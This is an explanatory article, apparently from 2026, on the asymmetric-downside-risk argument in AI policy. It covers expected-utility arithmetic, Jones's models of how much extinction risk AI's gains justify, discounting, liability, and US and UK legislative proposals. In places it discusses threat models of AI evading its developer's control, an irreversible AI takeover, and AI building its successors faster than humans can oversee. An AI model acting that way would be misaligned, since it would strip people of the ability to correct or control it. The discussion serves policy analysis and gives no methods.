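# Asymmetric downside risk in economic arguments for AI policy

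## What is the asymmetric-risk argument about AI?

The asymmetric-risk argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring very large gains but also carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that this imbalance gives governments and companies reason to take precautions now. A choice has an asymmetric downside when its worst possible loss is far larger, or far harder to reverse, than the gain given up by being cautious. Reasoning of this kind is older than AI. Many treaties and statutes single out irreversible or catastrophic risks for extra care, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), and since 2023 economists have built formal models of the same trade-off for AI.

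In this debate, a catastrophe is a very large loss of life or output, whether or not recovery is possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The debate is mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work and has effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The main worry is that such a system would pursue goals that conflict with human ones and that people would be unable to correct it. Accidents and deliberate misuse could also lead to disaster.

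Writers phrase the argument differently, but it usually runs like this:

1. AI may bring very large gains.
2. AI also brings some chance of a catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe would be larger than the gains, or impossible to reverse, or would fall on people who never chose the risk.
4. Precaution costs little by comparison.
5. So governments and developers should take precautions.

Supporters of precaution are often the people who expect most from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined *We Must Act Now* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement that warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, named for a person's stated probability that advanced AI leads to extinction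 or a similar disaster, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe how AI could speed up growth. Once machines can do every essential task, human labour stops limiting output, and growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, pointed out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same scenarios where it raises living standards most. So anyone who dismisses the danger because they think AI will never be powerful enough to kill everyone should probably doubt the largest gains too.

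In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that if there is even a 1 percent chance that people will build something within a decade that humanity might not survive, that is enough to warrant urgent research and investment in precautions. A reader who disagreed, in the comments on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1 percent. That estimate looks much less plausible now. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The same reader also objected that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not yet exist. The argument does assume, without stating it, that precautions would lower the risk. Amodei partly agrees with the objection as it applies to the past.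 He argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, whereas the models of 2026 are a rich source of evidence.

The asymmetric-risk argument depends heavily on the claim that precaution sacrifices little. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, defends this claim in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* by comparing a delay with a permanent loss. He writes that it may be worthwhile to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later". Amodei similarly writes that under a slower pace "progress will still seem fast". Yet the larger the gains from AI, the more people lose with each year of delay, which weakens the claim. Sunstein warns in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that a rule of eliminating the worst case runs into serious trouble if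 it imposes high costs, removes large benefits or creates new risks. An article in Lawfare favours such a rule when a risk of catastrophe is real but nobody can quantify it. The size of the sacrifice depends on the precaution, since letting outside evaluators work inside an AI company would give up little, while a worldwide halt with no end date would forfeit the gains altogether.

An AI catastrophe can be larger than the gains from AI, it can be irreversible, and it can harm people other than those who took the risk. These asymmetries are often presented together, but they are separate claims that support different policies.

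### A loss larger than the gain

Suppose a technology has a 98 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 2 percent chance of cutting it to one hundredth of its current level. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 1.96 times current income, an increase of about 96 percent. Anyone who cared only about expected income would accept the gamble.

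Most people would hesitate, because a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts income into wellbeing. They then compare expected utility, the average wellbeing over all outcomes, again weighted by probability. The risk aversion coefficient, gamma (γ), measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At other values, utility is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is income. For γ = 2, this equals −1/c, which is negative, but only differences in utility matter.

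| Outcome | Probability | Income | Log utility (γ = 1) | Utility at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | certain | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The technology works | 98% | 2 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| The technology fails | 2% | 0.01 | −4.605 | −100 |
| Average of the gamble | | 1.96 | +0.59 | −2.49 |

With log utility, the gamble is worth as much as a certain 80 percent raise, so it is better to accept it. At γ = 2, it is as bad as a certain 60 percent pay cut, so it is better to refuse it, even though the probabilities and payoffs are the same.

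This happens because, when γ is above 1, utility approaches a maximum however rich people become. At γ = 2 the maximum is zero, so someone who starts at −1 can never gain more than 1, while a 2 percent chance of −100 lowers expected utility by about 2, and no prize is large enough to make up for that. A person with log utility (γ = 1) would accept up to a 13 percent chance of the bad outcome in exchange for doubled income; at γ = 2 the limit is half a percent. The 98/2 gamble is worth taking only when γ is below about 1.6, and Jones uses values on both sides of that (1, 2 and 3). In his simplest model, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the extinction risk worth taking from one in three to 4 percent.

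The example is a flawed guide to extinction because everybody in it survives. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. At γ = 2, wellbeing is 6 today, 6.5 if income doubles, and −93 if income falls to one hundredth, about $400 a year. That last outcome is vastly worse than death. If extinction replaces destitution, the cautious person accepts the 98/2 gamble, since 0.98 × 6.5 is 6.37, above today's 6. Poverty on that scale may not really be so much worse than death, and the advice depends on whether it is. A model of extinction therefore needs to specify the utility of death as well as how utility varies with income.

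That price comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death from AI and gets $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US output per person. The calculation excludes any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies far more government spending against catastrophes.

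If the possible losses from AI are larger than the possible gains, that mainly supports spending on safety research, testing and defences until another dollar reduces risk by less than a dollar's worth. The difference in size alone is no reason to stop a technology whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

### A loss nobody can undo

After a recession, output recovers. After a war, people rebuild. Extinction leaves nobody to do the rebuilding, and Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, showed how to write this difference into a standard formula in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture:

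W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

W is the welfare of society, and E means an average over possible futures. The integral adds up the utility of consumption, u(c_t), over all future time t. The discount factor e^(−ρt) reduces the weight of later years at the rate ρ. The survival term S_t equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t for a few years but leaves S_t at 1. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes all later utility from the total.

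At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a future that continued like the present would be worth about 33 years of present wellbeing (1 divided by 0.03). A war that halved everyone's wellbeing for ten years would destroy a little over 4 of those years, and extinction would destroy all 33. At 1 percent, the war would destroy just under 5 years and extinction would destroy 100. The gap therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ, and the choice of rate is contentious. Economists commonly discount at 3 to 5 percent, which is sensible for streams of income. Leigh observes that a 5 percent rate, when applied to lives, implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

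Technologies may also bring a danger that persists year after year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over 40 years, a hazard of 1 percent a year leaves a 67 percent chance of survival, and a hazard of 2 percent leaves 45 percent. In Leigh's formula, a constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With ρ at 1 percent, a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year halves the value of the future, from 100 years of present wellbeing to 50.

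Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time is linear. That includes the costs of caution. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and no further progress can undo his death. To distinguish such losses from catastrophe, the argument needs to define an irreversible loss more strictly, as one that leaves no later generation able to put things right.

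Sunstein distinguishes harms that are different in kind from harms that matter because they close off choices. The second idea is option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It supports policies that buy time or preserve the ability to turn back, such as staged releases, a working off switch, or a slower pace while researchers learn. However, Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so developers would have to get the system's goals right on the first critical try. If Growiec and Prettner are right, the ability to turn back is very valuable, but only before that point.

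### A loss that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, illustrates it with a drive to work. The driver enjoys the trip, but other people breathe most of the exhaust. Suing individually would be hopeless for them, so a gasoline tax fits better. If the driver hits somebody, the harm is concentrated, and making the driver pay for it works well.

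Bengio applies the same idea to AI companies, which can profit from a risk that everyone bears. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Extra income is worth more to the poor, so people in poorer countries might accept a gamble that people in rich countries would refuse. Leigh notes that future generations cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.

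The natural remedy here is to make those who decide to take the risk pay for the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive for companies to find risks and build protections before release. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a Future of Life Institute proposal, calls for strict liability, under which a developer owes damages for catastrophic harm even if it was not careless.

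Liability weakens as the harm grows. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible. A firm that lacks the assets to compensate its victims is called judgment-proof, and it takes too little care because it will never pay the full damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether AI companies would be judgment-proof at about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. At $10 million per life, that sum would compensate for 2,000 deaths.

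Beyond that range, the rules have to take effect before the harm occurs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that for most risks they placed primary responsibility on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the public was the most exposed. Responsibility and exposure are split in the same way in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Those industries manage the split with mandatory standards and enforcement as well as liability, and the study describes comparable mechanisms for AI as at an early stage or absent.

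## Who uses the argument in policy, and what do they ask for?

Economists, ministers and legislators all used the asymmetric-risk argument in 2026, but they had different disasters in mind, and what they ask for depends a good deal on which one they mean. A large group of economists worried about jobs, while an Australian minister worried about human extinction. California's legislators had written a law around an accident that kills or injures more than 50 people.

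### A warning about jobs

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released on 13 July 2026. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Ben Bernanke, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz among the signatories, along with senior people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

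The economist Noah Smith reprinted the four-sentence statement in full on his blog Noahpinion, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. In the first three sentences, the signatories write that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, that this "could" transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and that it "could" bring risks as well as major gains in living standards. In the last, they write without hedging that their own profession, governments and the technology industry "must act now" to study what transformative AI will do to the economy and to set up institutions that steer it towards complementing people. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement. They propose no particular policy and set no dates.

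Job displacement is a much milder downside than extinction because an economy can recover from it and a government can compensate the people who lose out. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and one of the laureates who signed, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that displacement of 10 percent within the next decade was likely. That loss would be serious but would hardly outweigh major gains in living standards for everybody else.

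Korinek argues that governments should act before they have certainty, because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Nobody can improvise new institutions in the middle of such a change, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late. Winter and Bullock reason the same way in *Radical Optionality*. If a state needs years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, it has to start before transformative AI exists.

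The statement's critics mostly accept the forecast and object to the word "steer". In a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the host Ryan Bourne pointed out that the signatories put "steer" next to a warning about lost jobs, which suggests that government should push companies away from automation. Yet much of the long-run gain in productivity comes from automation. He added that at least two signatories want regulators to approve frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A reader who agrees that government should prepare for change may therefore end up supporting much more than that. Smith refused to sign because he expected the organisers to publish specific proposals later and the public to attribute them to him. The economist Henderson, in *This Is Something*, agreed with the first two points but found the call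 to steer troubling. In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, one of Brynjolfsson's business partners welcomed the call to understand AI but rejected the rest.

Acemoglu's reasons for signing give this objection some weight. He helped revise the text before he would sign it, and he wholeheartedly agreed with its ending because he thinks AI needs redirecting. In remarks in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), he called the industry's current focus on artificial general intelligence an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. So at least one influential signatory wants to change what companies build, and he does not regard that as a minor precaution.

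John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Bourne's guest, objected more broadly that he could find no market failure in the statement. Economists normally ask anyone proposing a regulation to identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule might fail. Cochrane also thinks government can deal with job losses if and when they appear, because productivity will rise slowly and people will adapt along the way.

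Cochrane and Korinek differ mainly on whether governments can wait for displacement before responding. If it builds up over twenty years, Cochrane is probably right that they can, but if it takes three, a retraining scheme designed afterwards would do little for the first people who needed it. The evidence so far doesn't settle how fast displacement will happen. Smith notes that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about what they were before ChatGPT. The Decoder cites a Federal Reserve Board study that found roughly 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected over three years, although its authors warn against reading that as a count of lost positions.

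Smith's scepticism stops at the labour market. He agrees that AI is a very severe security threat and that governments must act on it.

### Warnings about extinction and loss of control

Andrew Leigh gave a lecture on human extinction in May 2026 while serving as an Australian minister. He was concerned with losses from which humanity could never recover, a far stricter test than any in *We Must Act Now*.

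Leigh's requests are moderate by comparison. In the Australian Treasury lecture, he asks governments that already assess how new technologies affect jobs and growth to assess their effect on the hazard rate too. He wants more spending on prevention, which he thinks societies neglect, and more international cooperation, with a country of Australia's size specialising in something like cyber defence or model evaluation. His most restrictive suggestion concerns recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of AI systems designs the next. He says that slowing this loop or scrutinising it more heavily could be highly valuable even if it modestly delays new capabilities, but he does not call for a halt.

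Opinion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, seems to have moved in the same direction. Its *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understood the existential one. In September 2026, scholars from across the institution considered what regulatory action is necessary in *Is the AI existential threat real*.

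On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point, because the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The MP Liam Byrne questioned him about it and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute's staff wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, but that how far it will go is highly uncertain. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

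Burnham, like Korinek, is asking for action before anyone knows the answer, but he fears losing control over the technology itself. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for it: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Most of this would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. Requiring humans to keep control could sacrifice more if it came to mean that companies may not automate their own research.

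Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a national priority, but members of his administration have obtained voluntary precautions. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports that AI executives who met at the White House agreed to new internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight. The editorial calls extinction implausible but still favours mandatory disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability and more testing. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* takes much the same position. It expects "crisis risks", events that could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation, and supports regulation because of them. These examples suggest that people can support many of the current proposals without believing in the worst case.

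The strongest proposals depend more on believing the worst case. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar contrasts the bill with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan for a slower pace, which he considers insufficient. A permanent ban would give up most of the gains, so it makes sense only if the possible loss is close to total and nothing milder would prevent it.

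### What counts as catastrophic in law

Legislators need a definition of catastrophic risk that a court can apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

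Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law that borrows language from California's, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on that scale through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to do so. New York's legislators set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries in the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, but later amended the law to bring it close to California's.

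At the usual $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, half the property threshold, and 100 deaths match it. Either way, the catastrophe defined in the law is far smaller than Leigh's. The death of all 8 billion people alive today would be 160 million times as many deaths as the California threshold. Losses that reach the property threshold are not rare. The United States had 27 weather and climate disasters costing at least $1 billion each in 2024. A society clearly does recover from a catastrophe of the size the law describes.

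Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would limit regulation to "material" risks, meaning those that could disrupt human health or financial markets or that "cannot be easily corrected". This definition is closer to the idea of irreversibility, so it fits the asymmetric-risk argument better than a death count does. But a judge would find it harder to apply, because somebody has to decide in advance how easy a harm would be to correct.

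A low threshold can be defended on practical grounds. An accident that kills 60 people may reveal a flaw that could later kill many more, and a law that applied only to extinction could not be enforced. The threshold of 50 deaths sets the point at which the public is entitled to hear about a danger, and people can support it while believing that AI could do worse.

### What the laws would make developers do

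Duties mostly depend on the size of the model or the company, and regulators don't have to show first that a particular model is dangerous. California's law covers models whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Size is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, so a small firm with an unusually dangerous model could fall outside the law while a large firm with a harmless one would still have to comply.

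| Measure | Who has duties | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
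| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Independent verification, federal power to block dangerous models, no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification, federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Developers of advanced models, including those used only inside the company | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on the pace of development, liability |

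The two state laws mainly require disclosure. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed would have barred releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on published plans and prompt reports, as California's does. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue that brings a company within the stricter rules. Illinois has added annual independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. These rules require giving up very little, so they are easy to defend on the asymmetric-risk argument. But they protect mainly against disasters that follow smaller incidents, since a report filed 15 days after an irreversible loss of control would come too late to help.

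The three federal proposals would act earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

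The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of these proposals. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters if the danger comes from AI that builds its successors before the public sees it. CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI. Funding may be a further obstacle, as the Associated Press puts CAISI's at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

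None of these three would override stronger state laws, though the FRONTIER Act's original text would have barred state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The White House had earlier opposed a Republican's disclosure bill in Utah, and the bill then died in the state senate. Even a precaution that gives up almost none of AI's benefits can fail when officials prefer a single national rule or no rule at all.

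### Weighing the costs against a catastrophe

No quantified cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risk appears to have accompanied any of the five measures. Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of the federal bills. Legislatures rarely produce such analyses. Fiscal notes on state bills estimate the cost to the state budget, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates federal spending and the cost of mandates on business. Neither puts a value on the disasters that a law might prevent. Leigh cites economists' estimates of what a lower risk of extinction is worth, but does not apply them to any particular rule.

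If Congress passed one of these bills, the Commerce Department would have to write regulations and might then analyze their costs and benefits. Federal agencies normally do this for major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, agencies should put money values on effects where they can, count or describe the rest, and use break-even analysis when an important benefit is hard to measure. In a break-even analysis, the agency calculates how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be for the rule's total benefits to equal its costs, then judges whether a benefit that large is plausible.

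Suppose an AI safety rule costs $100 million a year, the scale at which federal rules usually need a full analysis. At $10 million per statistical life, the break-even point depends almost entirely on what the rule is supposed to prevent:

| Disaster | Value of the loss | Cut in annual probability that pays for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | $1.5 billion | 1 in 15 |
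| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of all 340 million people in the US | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 34 million |

A rule against the California kind of catastrophe would have to be remarkably effective to justify this cost. Almost any rule against extinction would pass the break-even test, which is as much a weakness of the method as a strength of the case. Supporters of a rule that slows American AI companies down could claim that it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 34 million, but so could supporters of a rule that speeds them up to beat less careful rivals. Break-even analysis cannot show which rule is better without some evidence about whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

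The 2003 guidance gives some protection against this. Agencies should present a full range of outcomes, with probabilities where possible, and describe plausible scenarios where scientists cannot supply probabilities. Worst-case analysis alone is usually inadequate. When the uncertainty comes from missing data, an agency may consider deferring its decision until it learns more. Deferral is awkward for AI because it delays regulation while development of the technology continues.

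The circular also tells agencies to generally assume risk neutrality, judging a gamble by its average monetary outcome. A risk-neutral analyst would accept the 98/2 gamble on income that a person with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 refuses. The Biden administration's revision of November 2023 gave agencies more room to account for risk aversion. It also cut the standard discount rate from 3 and 7 percent to 2 percent, with lower rates for effects in the distant future. In January 2025 Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

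The change in discount rate has a large effect on the present value of distant harms. A $100 loss fifty years from now counts as $37 today at 2 percent, $23 at 3 percent and $3 at 7 percent. For a $100 loss ten years away, the figures are $82, $74 and $51, so people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to care about the discount rate than about the return to risk neutrality.

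## How large a risk of extinction would AI's gains be worth?

Break-even analysis leaves open how much risk a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Jones built two small models of this choice in a 2023 working paper, which a journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Both models have a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone and maximizes expected utility. In the working paper, the chance of extinction the planner accepts ranges from zero to above 90 percent, depending mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer and whether AI also helps people live longer.

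### How long to leave the AI running

In the simple model, AI raises growth in consumption per person to a rate g, and each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to use it. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then enjoy consumption of c₀e^(gT) for ever, where c₀ is consumption today. Expected welfare is:

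EU = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

The population N and the discount rate ρ scale every option by the same factor, so they don't affect the best choice of T. A planner would therefore switch the AI off at the same time however patient they were.

Suppose the planner considers one more year of use. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, which is u(c) for each person. The gain is a rise in consumption by a proportion g, worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. Another year is worthwhile until the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when:

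v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. A 40-year-old with a value of statistical life of $10 million and 40 years left values each year at $250,000, which is about six times average annual consumption of around $40,000. The figure is well above 1 because the dollars that keep a person fed and housed are worth far more to them than the last few they spend.

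The planner should therefore switch the AI on only if g/δ is above 6. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the US average of the past 150 years, the yearly risk must be below about 1.7 percent. At a risk of 2 percent the ratio is 5, and the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. At 1 percent the ratio is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

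How long that takes depends on γ. With log utility, and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. (US income per person has risen roughly 18-fold since 1870.) At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent.

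| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The working paper has no results for γ = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, but the row for that value uses the same formula.

Under log utility, the planner accepts a larger total risk when the AI is safer per year, because a safer AI is worth running for much longer. The planner would run an AI with a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 percent for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the planner would run the same AI for 11 years at a total risk of 5 percent. The strange relationship between yearly and total risk under log utility is enough to make it hard to accept as a guide to the decision.

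The simple model also overstates what people give up by switching the AI off, because it assumes that growth then ends for good. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) instead assumes that the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year without AI, and it spreads the risk over time. For a planner with almost logarithmic utility, at 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner would no longer switch the AI on at all. In other cases, the results changed less.

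A larger problem is that the answer changes somewhere between a yearly risk of 1 percent and 2 percent, and nobody knows which is closer to the true risk. Jones calls both values "completely made up", and his second model doesn't require a value for the yearly risk.

### A single gamble

In the second model, the planner either adopts AI for ever or never adopts it. Adoption brings a one-time chance that everybody dies immediately. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The model gives a cutoff, the highest one-time risk at which adoption is still the better choice:

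cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

If welfare without AI is 95 percent of welfare with it, for example, the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 5 percent. Readers can then compare this cutoff with their own estimates of the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The objection may be right, but a reader who doubts the assumption can compare a lower probability of extinction with the same cutoff.

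Welfare in this model is the sum of everyone's utility over time, including people not yet born. Jones assumes a discount rate of 1 percent after allowing for births, and a mortality rate of 1 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The two rates add up to an effective discount rate of 2 percent. The value of a year of life is again 6 times consumption.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
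|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The row for γ = 1.5 again follows from his formula and falls between the results that people usually quote. A planner with that degree of risk aversion would accept an extinction risk of about one in ten for faster growth alone. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) put the cutoff at 33 percent for log utility and at 2 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3.

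### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

The column for infinite consumption represents a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because each doubling of consumption adds at least as much wellbeing as the one before, and endless doublings add an infinite amount. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

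When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today, 6.9 when people are ten times richer, and never more than 7, however much consumption grows.

The 7.1 percent cutoff follows in two steps. The first assumes that, without AI, consumption would stay at today's level forever. The planner then chooses between a guaranteed 6 and a gamble that yields 7 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The two have equal expected value when the chance of survival is 6/7, so the highest acceptable risk under this assumption is 1/7, or about 14 percent.

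But people would get richer without AI too. The gap between their utility and the ceiling is 1/c, which shrinks by 2 percent a year at ordinary growth. At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, closing a permanent gap of one unit would be worth 1/0.02, or 50. Closing a gap that would shrink by 2 percent a year anyway is worth 1/0.04, or 25. Ordinary growth therefore halves the singularity's advantage, and the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. At γ = 3, the same steps give 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 percent.

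So the case for great caution about growth depends on the ceiling, and the evidence for a ceiling is indirect. Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, but those estimates describe people facing ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people value a fifty-fold increase. Houlden also relays Philip Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise as people invent new things to buy. A thousand years ago, for example, a person with unlimited money could not buy antibiotics. If a singularity raised the ceiling at γ = 2 by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff would more than double, to about 16 percent.

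### If AI also lengthens lives

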